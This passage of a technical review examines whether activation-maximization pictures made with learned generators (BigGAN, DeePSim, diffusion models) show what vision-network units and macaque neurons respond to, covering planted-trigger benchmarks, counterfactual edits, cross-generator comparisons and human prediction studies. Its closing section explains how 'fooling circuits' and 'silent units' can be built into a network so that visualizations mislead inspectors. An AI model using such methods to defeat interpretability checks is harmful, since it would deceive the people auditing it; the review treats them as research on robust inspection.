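|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | fine-tuned BigGAN | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | words, no pictures | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| FEUD | patch refined by a diffusion model | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | pixels | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
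| SNAFUE | patches of real images | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

The BigGAN entry shows that a strong prior doesn't necessarily hide an unnatural association, but its success didn't come from the generator alone. The entrants also penalized patches that resembled the target class and compared the network with a clean one. Prototype Generation deliberately used weak priors, arguing that stronger ones could add plausible details that don't reflect what the network learned. It found three of the four triggers, as did FEUD, which produced the most realistic pictures. Four triggers are too few to rank the methods.

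The wrong guess of boxing gloves for "punching bag" may reflect something the output does respond to, since boxing gloves presumably appear in many ordinary photographs of punching bags. Content other than the trigger was therefore not necessarily added by the generator. Planted triggers can test whether a method finds something the unit responds to, but they provide little information about what the generator adds. They may also be easier to find than natural dependences because, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, planting tends to create an unusually strong association.

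A more recent benchmark specifies the dependence exactly. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 models that each combine an object detector with an attribute detector. If the object is present but the attribute is missing, the model lowers the object's score by an adjustable amount. A bird detector might give its full score only to birds on a beach. Some dependences are deliberately unusual. One suit detector, for example, responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit. These unusual cases would be the most useful for testing a learned prior, because if a generator usually draws men in suits, a picture of a woman in one is good evidence about the detector.

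Li and colleagues used the benchmark to test an AI agent rather than activation maximization. The agent proposes an attribute, generates or edits images so that they have or lack it, and measures the model's score again. In one run, it concluded that a teddy bear detector depended on educational settings. It then generated new images with and without such settings and found that images of a child interacting with the bear scored highest. Without this second round, the agent would have mistaken educational settings, which appear alongside the relevant feature, for the feature itself.

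### Raising and lowering a unit in a photograph

Augustin and colleagues use DiG-IN to edit real photographs, and call the results neuron counterfactuals. They find the starting noise and text inputs with which Stable Diffusion reproduces a photograph, then change these inputs to raise or lower one unit's activation. A segmentation model outlines the class object, and a penalty discourages changes inside the outline.

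Augustin and colleagues applied the method to units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 that earlier annotators had labelled as spurious. For a unit linked to "fiddler crab", raising the activation made the background sandier, and lowering it removed the sand. Changing a unit linked to "prairie chicken" had the same effect on dry grass. The animals hardly changed, but they report that the classifier's confidence in the class changed dramatically. An older method that optimizes pixels reached higher activations, but it produced artificial patterns and mostly lowered the class confidence.

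The appendix adds a numerical check on four spurious units and four "core" units, which annotators had linked to the object itself. For each edited photograph, Augustin and colleagues mapped the regions that activate the unit and measured how much of the map lay outside the object. The share was 0.77 to 0.86 for the spurious units and 0.31 to 0.50 for the core units. As they point out, the penalty inflates these shares even for core units, because the search has to raise the activation mainly through the background. The share also depends on the object's size. If a crab fills a fifth of the picture, a completely even map gives a share of 0.80. Comparing two units from the same class reduces this problem, and the spurious unit still has the larger share, at 0.86 against 0.50 for "fiddler crab" and 0.82 against 0.44 for "prairie chicken".

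The change in class confidence shows that the unit matters to the class, but not that the sand activates the unit. The unit feeds directly into the class output, so if its weight there is positive, raising its activation raises that output, whether the sand or some other visible change was responsible.

An edit made by a generator can also change several things at once. Augustin and colleagues note that even a local change to the text input tends to affect the whole picture. In the two-pixel model, suppose the photograph is (2, 1.6), a mower on grass, and the unit has weights (1, 0). An edit that follows the gradient through the generator moves along (1, 0.8), so lowering the activation to 0 produces (0, 0). The mower and the grass disappear together, although the mower accounts for the entire drop. If a penalty held the mower fixed, the search could not lower the activation at all, which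 would correctly show that grass doesn't affect the activation. The penalty in DiG-IN helps separate the object from its background in this way, but it can't separate the sand from shells, shadows or lighting that usually accompany it.

In another experiment, Augustin and colleagues edited images of a fireboat and an alligator to increase activation along a feature direction that Neuhaus and colleagues had identified as spurious for "great white shark". The surface of the water changed and the classifier predicted a shark, although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no shark appeared. The change in the water is the most obvious explanation, but an edit can also contain a pattern that people don't notice.

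### Editing the network's representation

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change a photograph's representation inside a vision model and then decode it into a picture. Their units are features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the representations of small image patches. If h is a patch's representation, z the feature's activation there and d the feature's direction, the edited representation is

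h + (γ − 1) z d

A γ of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature's contribution, and values above 1 strengthen it. The method edits only the patches where the feature is most active. This isolates one feature inside the model more precisely than DiG-IN does. However, a learned decoder generates the picture, and it may still turn one change in the representation into several visible changes.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the edits help predict the feature's response to new photographs. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, two photographs and evidence about a feature, and asked it to choose the photograph that activated the feature more. The two photographs had similar overall representations, which made the choice harder. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table shows the results for DINOv3 features on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs,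 and on ImageNet.

| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with high activation | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus edits | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Photographs with high and low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus edits | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The edits helped a little with birds, where features often differ in subtle ways, but slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Adding low-activation photographs helped more in both cases and requires no generator. But the main reason for making edits is that such photographs can't always separate properties that occur together, such as the presence of a pattern and its density.

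### Covering part of a picture

The simplest edit is to cover part of a generated picture and measure the activation again, as earlier researchers did with photographs for the places network. If covering the mower lowers the activation of the "lawn mower" output but covering the grass doesn't change it, the grass is probably added structure.

Covering a region with a grey rectangle can give misleading results, because the rectangle has sharp edges and looks unlike anything in the training photographs. It is safer to try several fillings, such as pavement, bare soil and a blurred copy of the region, and to cover an equal area elsewhere as a control.

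Covering one element at a time can also miss required structure. Suppose a picture contains two wheels, a wheel detector responds to each with a value of 5, and the unit's activation is the larger of the two values. Covering either wheel leaves the activation at 5, so an investigator might conclude that neither wheel matters, although covering both would reduce the activation to 0. Generated pictures often repeat the same pattern, so this mistake is a real risk. Covering also can't reveal elements that would suppress the unit but are absent from the picture, so investigators need to add elements too.

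### Checks against retrieved photographs

Real photographs can show whether a classifier's behavior on generated images also occurs outside the generator. Augustin and colleagues studied a CLIP classifier that assigns each image the class name whose text representation matches it best. They used DiG-IN to find images for which CLIP gave a class a high probability and an ordinary ImageNet classifier gave it a low one. CLIP labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". It also chose "space bar" for an image of those words in front of outer space.

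They then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for similar pictures with queries such as "an image of an arch bridge". For the bridge and the spoon, they found many photographs that produced the same error. The other two checks were weaker. The ImageNet classifier also labelled some waffles as waffle irons with high confidence, probably because its training photographs often show the two together. The search returned only a few images that fitted the "space bar" pattern.

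The retrieved photographs show that the errors occur, but not how often. The search tool uses CLIP to rank images, so it may favour photographs that cause this kind of mistake. ImageNet's labelled validation photographs give better evidence on frequency because CLIP had no part in choosing them. CLIP labelled 14% of the viaduct photographs "steel arch bridge", though that percentage is rough because it represents only seven of 50 photographs.

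Photographs of mowers usually include grass, so collecting more of them doesn't show whether the unit requires the grass or the prior added it. Comparing photographs with and without grass requires holding the mower constant, for example by using similar mowers on grass and on concrete. But the mowers on concrete may be newer or indoors, so it helps to include several kinds of background.

### An order for the tests

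Tests with planted features evaluate a visualization method, while covering, editing and retrieval evaluate its picture of a particular unit. For someone who wants to visualize many units, a sensible order is:

1. Plant a few known dependences in a copy of the network, and visualize it with the intended generator and settings. Include some that contradict what photographs usually show. This is expensive, but one set of tests can inform the interpretation of many units.
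2. For each unit, compare the activation of the generated picture with that of the best available photographs. If a photograph does much better, improve the search or try another generator before interpreting the picture. This comparison can't detect added structure.
3. Cover each visible element, alone and together with the others, using several fillings. Then paste the elements into photographs that lack them. Each measurement takes only one pass through the network.
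4. Write down what the unit appears to require, and use this to predict its activation on new photographs. Choose pairs that differ in the element in question and are otherwise as similar as possible.
5. Where suitable photographs don't exist, make the missing pairs with a generator. Produce several versions of each edit, check what else changed, and reverse the other changes one at a time.

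## The same unit visualized through different generators

Covering part of a picture tests one element at a time, but an investigator can also repeat the search for the same unit with a second generator. Only the prior changes, so the features that appear in both pictures may be ones the unit requires. A feature that appears in only one may not be required, especially if the other picture activates the unit just as strongly.

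In the two-pixel model, if a unit ignores grass, removing the correlation from the prior removes the grass from the unit's picture without changing the activation. If the unit gives grass a weight of 0.5, the picture is (2, 1.86) with the correlation and (2, 1) without it, so the grass remains.

Trusting only the features that appear in both generators' pictures can mislead in two ways. If both generators have learned to draw grass around the object a unit responds to, grass will appear in both pictures even though the unit ignores it. A feature the unit does respond to can also be missing from one picture. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of its response to wheels and its response to dark spots. A generator that mostly draws vehicles will produce wheels, and one that mostly draws animals will produce spots, so an investigator who keeps only shared features will discard both.

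### Two simultaneous searches on one site

Wang and Ponce (2026) ran this comparison on neurons, using DeePSim for its flexible textures and BigGAN for its realistic objects. Two macaques had electrodes in V1, V4 and posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT). In each session, the experimenters chose one responsive site and ran two CMA-ES searches on it at the same time, one through each generator. The monkey saw each image for 100 milliseconds, and the image's score was the average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. Images from the two searches alternated, so drift in the recording or the monkey's alertness would affect both about equally.

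Wang and Ponce completed 170 paired searches and kept 154 after excluding unstable or short recordings. Most sites picked up several neurons at once, and some electrodes contributed more than one session, so the 154 searches do not represent 154 separate neurons. A search counted as successful if the firing rate in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two.

| Area | DeePSim searches that succeeded | BigGAN searches that succeeded |
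|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The criterion is lenient because it can use the best moment of a search, but Wang and Ponce found the same pattern across areas when they used the last two generations instead.

The V1 result shows the risk of using a single realistic generator. BigGAN would still have produced a sharp picture of an object for each of the ten sites, although the site's responses had hardly shaped it, and a researcher could have detected this failure only from the firing rates. The same would have happened in almost half of the V4 sessions.

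BigGAN's first images evoked stronger responses than DeePSim's in all three areas, but DeePSim overtook it in V1 and V4 within a few generations. In the V4 sessions where both searches succeeded, the final DeePSim images reached 90% of the session's highest average response, compared with 78% for the BigGAN images. In PIT, both reached 82%. BigGAN needed about 18 generations there to achieve 80% of its improvement, while DeePSim needed 22.

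A weaker response through one generator doesn't prove that the generator can't produce the image a unit responds to, because the search may fail to find it. Wang and Ponce demonstrated this with a simulated bell-shaped response whose maximum was 1. They searched for the maximum through invertible networks of increasing depth, so some code always produced it, but the search fell further short as the networks got deeper. BigGAN might likewise be harder to search than DeePSim, whatever the neurons respond to. Wang and Ponce argue that DeePSim should then have evoked stronger responses in every area, which it did not. This rules out a constant disadvantage for BigGAN as the whole explanation, though search difficulty could still contribute to the differences.

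### Different pictures with a shared patch

At one PIT site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface. The BigGAN search began with something like an alpaca and ended with a bird-like creature on grass. The two sets of final images evoked about the same firing rate, and both contained a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the BigGAN image. The edge may therefore be necessary for the response, while the bird and the grass may come from BigGAN's prior. At a second site, BigGAN produced a dark rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSim produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red patch in the same place.

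Someone who had seen only the first BigGAN picture might have reported that the neuron detects birds. In an interview with John (2026) for *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*, Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be misleading.

To test whether such shared patches are common, Wang and Ponce mapped where image content varied with a site's responses. They passed all the images from a search through AlexNet, whose last convolutional layer represents an image on a 13 × 13 grid. At each grid position, they fitted a linear model that predicted the site's responses from the features there. The map of how well these models fit is called an attribution mask. The masks from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when both searches came from the same site, and 0.004 when they came from different sites.

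The difference is too consistent to be chance, but 0.13 is a weak correlation, and the values for individual sites ranged from −0.18 to 0.60. A mask also shows only the location of the important content. Each site responds to a fixed part of the visual field, so its two masks could be alike even if different features drove the response. The fitted weights are more informative about which features mattered. Their median correlation was 0.034 for searches on the same recording channel and 0.003 for different channels, according to the Wang and Ponce supplementary data.

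Another test used the features of an adversarially robust ResNet-50 to compare the most activating images from the two generators. The average similarity was 0.414 for pairs from the same site and 0.397 for pairs from different sites, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 in both groups. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, a same-site pair is more alike than a different-site pair only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

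Wang and Ponce also fitted a model to the responses from each search and used it to produce a new image that emphasized the important features. This raised the similarity to 0.539 for the same site and 0.521 for different sites, but hardly changed the gap between them. With AlexNet features the gap was larger, at 0.481 against 0.439. Similarity was higher for the same site in all these tests, so the effect is probably real. But it is small, which suggests that the bird's neck and the orange-red patch are unusually clear cases.

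Artificial units are useful for this comparison because their responses contain no noise. Images were most similar when repeated searches for one unit used the same generator, less similar when they used different generators, and least similar when both the unit and the generator differed. Changing the generator therefore altered the images more than changing the random starting point did, though some of the similarity between images of the same unit remained.

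### Early and late responses

In PIT, the average rates were equal, but the timing of the responses differed. DeePSim's optimized images evoked more activity between 50 and 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's evoked more from 110 milliseconds onward. In V4, DeePSim's images evoked more activity early on, and BigGAN's never evoked more than DeePSim's.

A site's two images also tended to be less similar when the responses to them differed more in time course, with a correlation of −0.29 across 87 pairs. The difference in time course accounts for only about 9% of the variation in similarity, but the difference in average firing rate predicted even less.

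One possible reason is that a site's preferences change while it is responding. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes separate evidence that cells in the face-selective patches of macaque cortex first respond to any object and then quickly switch to faces. If PIT sites behave similarly, the DeePSim picture may show more of what drives the early response and the BigGAN picture more of what drives the late one. A feature found in only one of the pictures could then be needed during only part of the response. Separate searches that count only early or only late spikes would test this.

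### Checking that a search reached a peak

Two pictures can also differ because one search stopped too soon. In 55 further experiments, which included two more monkeys, Wang and Ponce started from the final BigGAN code and varied it along 10 to 20 perpendicular directions. They chose the steps so that the images changed by about the same amount along each direction. A bell-shaped response curve would suggest that the search had reached a peak, while a ramp would suggest that it had stopped before reaching one.

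After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the curves with a significant effect were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps. After weaker searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps. The curves therefore help check the comparison between generators. Where they are mostly ramps, a better image lies nearby, and continuing the search may make the two generators' images more similar.

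### Local features or several unrelated ones

Wang and Ponce consider two explanations for sites that respond equally to such different pictures. A site may respond to a local feature, such as a curved edge, that fits into many scenes. Or it may respond to several unrelated things, a property called superposition, and each generator may produce the one it renders best. They favour local features, but say superposition may still occur during parts of the response.

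The examples support their view well, but the measurements support it only weakly. Images from the same site were slightly more alike than images from different sites, which should not be the case if every site responded to several unrelated things and each generator found a different one. This small average difference could mean that most sites respond to a shared feature that these measures barely detect, or equally that only a minority of sites respond to one.

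A third possibility is that each search excited a different neuron, since the recordings from most sites combined several neurons. One neuron might respond to brown curves and its neighbour to birds, so the site would seem to encode both although neither neuron did. Recordings from well-isolated single neurons would help distinguish these explanations. It would also help to cut the shared patch out of both pictures, then show the patch and the remaining pictures separately to the same site. The local-feature explanation predicts a strong response to the patch alone and weaker responses to the pictures without it.

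Wang and Ponce acknowledge that the generators differ in architecture and training objective as well as style, and that they did not separate the effects of these differences. "Texture" and "object" are therefore convenient labels, but neither property has been shown to cause the differences between V1, V4 and PIT. They suggest varying one property of a generator at a time. Using generators that differ in many ways is still helpful for someone who only wants to know which content remains when the prior changes, because such generators are less likely to add the same things.

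### Network units in the two generators

Artificial units did not show the pattern found in the visual cortex. Wang and Ponce ran 97,730 gradient searches on units in a standard and a robust ResNet-50, with various optimizers and step sizes. The median activation was 5.22 through DeePSim and 1.12 through BigGAN, and DeePSim produced higher activations in every layer. It also did so when they replaced gradients with evolutionary algorithms, which they tested on two other networks as well.

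In the robust ResNet-50, the gap was smaller in the final, object-classifying layer than in earlier ones, but it did not close. Wang and Ponce attribute this to the known tendency of such networks to rely on texture, and conclude that none of them matches PIT's equal response to both generators. The comparison isn't quite even, though the conclusion may still be right. For units in deeper layers, DeePSim needed more generations to overtake BigGAN. A monkey experiment allows few generations and produces noisy scores, so some of the equality in PIT could come from DeePSim searches that ended before they had caught up. Adding realistic noise to the network units and stopping after the same number of images would show how large this effect is.

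Given this result, choosing visualizations by activation alone would always favour the DeePSim picture, even for a class output. The BigGAN picture may still be useful because it shows an arrangement of whole objects that DeePSim seldom produces. But when the DeePSim picture reaches nearly five times the activation, the BigGAN picture clearly lacks much of what activates the unit.

### A diffusion model trained only on faces

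Zhou and colleagues kept the same 100 DINOv3 features but replaced the prior in EnergyDPS, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, with one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces.

| Prior | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5791 | 6.7821 |
| Faces only | 0.4790 | 6.7421 |

They conclude that the prior affects the explanation, and that readers should interpret each explanation relative to its prior. This is good advice, but the table supports it only indirectly. Both scores measure only how good an image looks, so they can't show whether its content changed, and NRQM barely moved. The table also omits the activations reached with the face model, so the lower quality may partly reflect features that a face generator can hardly activate.

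A more direct test would be to show people both sets of pictures for each feature and compare their descriptions. If a feature produced heart shapes with the ImageNet model and heart-shaped details within faces with the face model, the heart would probably be something the feature requires, because a face model is unlikely to add one otherwise.

Zhou and colleagues also visualized one ordinary DINOv3 neuron with MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS. The pictures differed drastically, which they take as a sign of superposition. This result alone is ambiguous, because the three methods use different priors and would disagree somewhat about any unit. A second comparison, which used only EnergyDPS, is more convincing. GPT-5.4 rated how clearly four pictures of the same unit shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.24 for 100 neurons and 2.90 for 100 transcoder features. Because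 both groups had the same prior, something else must explain the neurons' lower score, plausibly superposition. Disagreement between generators is therefore easier to interpret for units whose pictures agree within each generator.

### Generators with the same correlations

Agreement between two generators is weak evidence of what a unit responds to if both learned from similar photographs, even if they share no training images. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained two diffusion models, a convolutional network and a transformer, on each of two separate sets of 30,000 small face images. Given the same starting noise, all four models produced similar faces. These faces were more like each other than like the closest training images, so the models were not copying.

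Much of the similarity follows from two simple statistics, the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the training images. If a diffusion model could use only these, starting noise x_T with standard deviation σ_T would always lead to the image

x_0 = μ + Σ^½ (Σ + σ_T² I)^(−½) (x_T − μ)

where I is the identity matrix. Nothing else about the training images enters the formula, and two large random samples of photographs have almost the same μ and Σ. The formula's images visibly resembled those of the trained models. When Wang and colleagues instead divided the photographs so that the two sets had different means or variances, the models agreed much less.

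For a linear unit and a zero-mean Gaussian prior, the average image under the tilted distribution is βΣw, so the structure the prior adds depends on its covariance Σ. Two diffusion models with different architectures and no shared training images will add the same grass if grass appears with mowers equally often in both training sets.

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) likewise found that two models trained on non-overlapping sets of images learn nearly the same function if the sets are large enough, though some samples still differ. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025), two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 celebrity portraits generated similar images from heavy noise, but their outputs diverged when there was only a little noise to remove. The early, noisy steps mostly determine the layout, so the outputs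 of two such models are probably most alike in an object's surroundings, where a prior is likely to add content that doesn't affect the unit's activation.

Training does not fix the orientation of a GAN's code space, so the same code can give unrelated images in two training runs. GANs from both runs may still generate lawns under mowers equally often. DeePSim and BigGAN differ, but both were trained on ImageNet, so they may share such biases too.

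The two-pixel model can show how much the choice of second generator matters. Suppose again that the unit's weight on grass is either 0 or 0.5, with equal probability, and that the mower pixel averages 2. The first generator has a correlation of 0.8, and its sample shows grass. The last column gives the probability that the unit responds to grass if the second generator's sample also shows grass.

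| Correlation in the second generator | Chance of grass if the unit responds to it | Chance of grass if it doesn't | Probability after grass in both samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96.8% | 94.5% | 51.2% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| −0.8 | 15.9% | 5.5% | 74.8% |

A second generator with the same correlation adds almost nothing to the 50.6% from the first sample. A generator that usually produces mowers without grass is much more informative, although it will seldom produce grass even for a unit that responds to grass.

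Before starting, an investigator can estimate how often each generator puts mowers on grass by generating mowers without guidance from the unit and counting. If both generators nearly always add grass, a third one trained on mowers in showrooms would be a better choice. Another option is a search without a learned generator, such as MACO, because any grass in its picture can't have come from a generator's training photographs.

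## Whether realistic images help people predict a unit

After collecting pictures of a unit from several generators, a researcher still has to infer what the unit responds to. Studies with human participants have measured whether people like or can name such pictures, whether they agree on what the pictures show, and whether the pictures help them predict the unit's response to new images. Only the last measure tests an explanation of the unit. For example, a unit might respond to lawn mowers and ignore grass, while a generator draws four sharp pictures of mowers on lawns. Every rater might write "lawn mower on grass" and give the pictures full marks for clarity, but wrongly expect a weaker response to a mower on concrete.

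### Ratings and agreement

Zhou and colleagues ran a pilot study on the same 100 DINOv3 features for which EnergyDPS had the best image-quality scores. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, looked at sets of four pictures without knowing which method had made them. For each set, they wrote a short description of what the pictures had in common and rated the clarity of that shared concept from 1 to 4.

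| Measure | EnergyDPS | DiffExplainer | MACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from people | 2.92 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Average score from GPT | 2.90 | 2.14 | 2.09 |
| Average score from Gemini | 3.09 | 1.90 | 2.57 |
| Variance of descriptions | 0.2505 | 0.2643 | 0.2917 |

The last row measures agreement among the raters. Zhou and colleagues converted the descriptions into CLIP text embeddings and calculated their variance, giving more weight to descriptions with higher clarity scores. A lower variance means the raters described the pictures more similarly.

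People preferred the EnergyDPS pictures by about one point on a scale that spans only three. The gain in agreement was smaller, with the variance of people's descriptions 14% lower than for MACO and 5% lower than for DiffExplainer. People found MACO's and DiffExplainer's pictures about equally unclear, yet described DiffExplainer's more consistently. Vague descriptions can also agree, since the variance is zero if every rater writes "texture". AI raters aren't a safe replacement for human ones, because Gemini scored MACO well above DiffExplainer where people saw almost no difference.

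The study's participants did not have to predict anything, and the comparison did not include real photographs. The ratings therefore show that EnergyDPS produces sets of pictures with a recognizable common theme, but not that the theme activates the feature. Zhou and colleagues already have the descriptions, so a follow-up would take little work. They could give each description to new participants and ask which of two photographs activates the feature more.

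The user study in DEXTER, by Carnemolla and colleagues, comes slightly closer to testing the classifier, because participants compared the generated pictures with heatmaps of real photographs. They could answer that a picture matched in appearance, matched in meaning, or had no similarity, and they chose "no similarity" less often for DEXTER than for DiffExplainer. The difference between the methods was statistically significant (p = 0.032). The heatmaps let participants compare the pictures with something the generator didn't produce, but they show photographs the classifier has already processed, so a match doesn't show that a picture would help anyone predict the response to another photograph.

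The participants who rated DEXTER's written bias reports knew about the biases in the training data. This let them check whether a report mentioned the right bias, but it may also have led them to read that bias into vague wording. Their scores averaged 4.20 and 4.10 out of 5 for the two reports on the biased classifier, and 3.89 and 3.88 for those on the balanced one. Like the BrainDiVE raters' judgments of picture content, these scores are opinions, in this case about a text.

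For class outputs, researchers can at least check whether people name the right class. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate pictures and, in one part of the study, to describe them without hints. Descriptions of pictures from VITAL, their generator-free method, were much closer to the true class name than descriptions of pictures from MACO or DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics. But a correct name may not show what the classifier relies on. In an example from Carnemolla and colleagues, the five most active features for "dog sled" in a robust ResNet-50 all responded to something other than the sled. If a generator drew a perfect sled, people would name the class correctly but wouldn't see what those features respond to.

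### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

The first prediction experiments tested methods that use no learned generator. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested channels throughout GoogLeNet. In the main experiment, each participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very weakly. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and chose the one that activated the channel strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

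Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references, made by the method of Olah and colleagues, and 92% of the time with photographs. Their correct answers also came 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. Without references they were close to chance. Only ten people took part, but a second experiment with 23 found a larger gap in the comparable condition, 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay participants, and channels chosen for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones. When participants rated how intuitive the synthetic images were, their ratings varied widely.

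Photographs may have an advantage here because the new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to explain how a network behaves on natural images, and this reply seems reasonable for that purpose.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. Photographs again worked better than synthetic images for every network, giving an accuracy of around 80%. An adversarially robust ResNet-50 gave more useful synthetic images than the ordinary version.

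They then made the task harder for two of the networks. The new strongly activating photograph came from around the 99th percentile, and the weakly activating one from similarly far above the bottom, rather than from the very ends of each unit's range. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. People had evidently learned what the most extreme images look like and little about the rest. EnergyDPS might help because it can generate pictures with moderate activation, such as the tennis courts without a ball, but nobody seems to have tried this.

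A generator might also close the gap in the easier task, since its pictures can show a feature in its usual surroundings, as photographs do. But high accuracy on natural photographs would not show that people had identified the right feature. The two-pixel model makes this precise. Suppose a unit responds only to the mower pixel, and a participant sees two random images and chooses the one that better fits an explanation. For Gaussian images, if the explanation's score has correlation ρ with the unit's activation, the participant is right with probability

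½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

The middle row below is the explanation someone would take from the average picture under a prior where mower and grass have a correlation of 0.8. In that picture, the grass pixel is 0.8 times as strong as the mower pixel. The columns differ in the correlation between mower and grass in the test images.

| Explanation | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
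| Mower only (correct) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mower and grass | 91% | 79% | 70% |
| Grass only | 80% | 50% | 20% |

With natural pairs, a participant who wrongly believes that the unit detects only grass is still right 80% of the time. Pairs from opposite ends of the unit's range would make this explanation seem even more accurate, because a strongly activating image nearly always has more grass than a weakly activating one. The test can expose grass that a generator has added only if it includes photographs of mowers without grass and grass without mowers.

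### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* to separate features that usually occur together. They took photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel, made two copies of each, and covered a different part of each copy with a plain square. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

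This is a direct test of the claim that optimization isolates what causes a response, and the results were disappointing. Participants who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because they could often guess which part of a photograph was important. Accuracy rose to 67% with synthetic references and to 66 to 67% with the other kinds, which included ordinary photographs, a mixture of synthetic images and photographs, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The two lead researchers, who knew the method well, also took the test and scored in the same range.

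Fel and colleagues adapted this task to compare MACO with the method of Olah and colleagues, and analysed answers from 174 people. MACO has no generator, but it gives every picture the average frequency spectrum of real photographs, which is a weak natural-image prior. Compared with no visualization, MACO's pictures multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, or by 2 when a mask hid the less important regions. Olah and colleagues' method had no significant effect.

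This is the best evidence that making pictures more natural can help people predict a network, but it concerns only class outputs. Someone who recognizes a peacock in the picture can choose the photograph in which the peacock is less covered, without learning anything else about the output. In a pilot study with the original placement of the squares, people who saw no visualization were right 83% of the time, because one square often covered only background. Fel and colleagues therefore put both squares on objects or parts of objects in the main study. Even then, a realistic generator could do well by producing a recognizable peacock, whatever the output depends on.

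In the most recent test of this kind, Görgün and colleagues had 42 people choose between options based on a visualization. For hidden units of a ResNet-50, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the method of Olah and colleagues. VITAL optimizes an image so that the network's activations match those for photographs that excite the unit, which may explain why its pictures help people recognize similar ones. The test covered only nine hidden units, and the paper reports no score for the photographs alone, so it is unclear whether VITAL's images help people more than the photographs would.

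No one appears to have published an experiment in which people predict a unit's responses from activation-maximization pictures made with a learned generator. In the closest results, models made the predictions instead of people. Ponce and colleagues used AlexNet to predict monkey neurons' responses from evolved images, and GPT-5.6-Terra predicted the responses of DINOv3 features with the help of generated edits.

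Cost is one likely reason for the missing experiment. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) puts the cost of the nine-network study at $12,000 and proposes replacing the participants with an image-similarity model. The model compares each of the two new photographs with a unit's nine reference images and chooses the one with the closest single match. Researchers could give the model pictures from DeePSim, BigGAN and EnergyDPS for thousands of units and keep human participants for the most informative comparisons. However, the model would match the added grass as readily as the mower, so it also needs test photographs that separate the two.

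### Networks built to mislead

Even if visualizations work for most networks, someone could alter a network so that they fail. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did this to GoogLeNet with a small "fooling circuit". It gives an output A the behaviour of a feather detector F on photographs and the visualization of a doughnut detector D. The circuit relies on a classifier E, trained to return 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image at any stage of the search. With a large constant k, its remaining parts can be written as

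B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During the search, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D, and the gradient leads to a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues installed such circuits throughout the last layer and could make its outputs' visualizations show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

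A photorealistic generator would make this trick harder, because E has to tell the generated pictures from photographs. DeePSim's texture-like pictures would offer less protection. Even a photorealistic generator would not be a reliable defence, because someone who knew which generator an inspector would use could train E on its pictures. EnergyDPS also shows the network a blurry predicted image in its early steps, which largely settle the layout, and E might recognize that blurry image easily.

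Another of their alterations needs no classifier. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they added "silent units" that stay at zero for every training photograph and become active only when a search pushes activations beyond the range that photographs produce. All 512 units of the layer then gave nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change. Whether the silent units become active depends more on the activation a search reaches than on how realistic its image is. EnergyDPS, tuned to about the activation of the top photographs, would probably leave them inactive. An unrestricted search through a generator could still activate them, since such searches can far exceed the activation of the best photograph, as XDream's did for the goldfish output.

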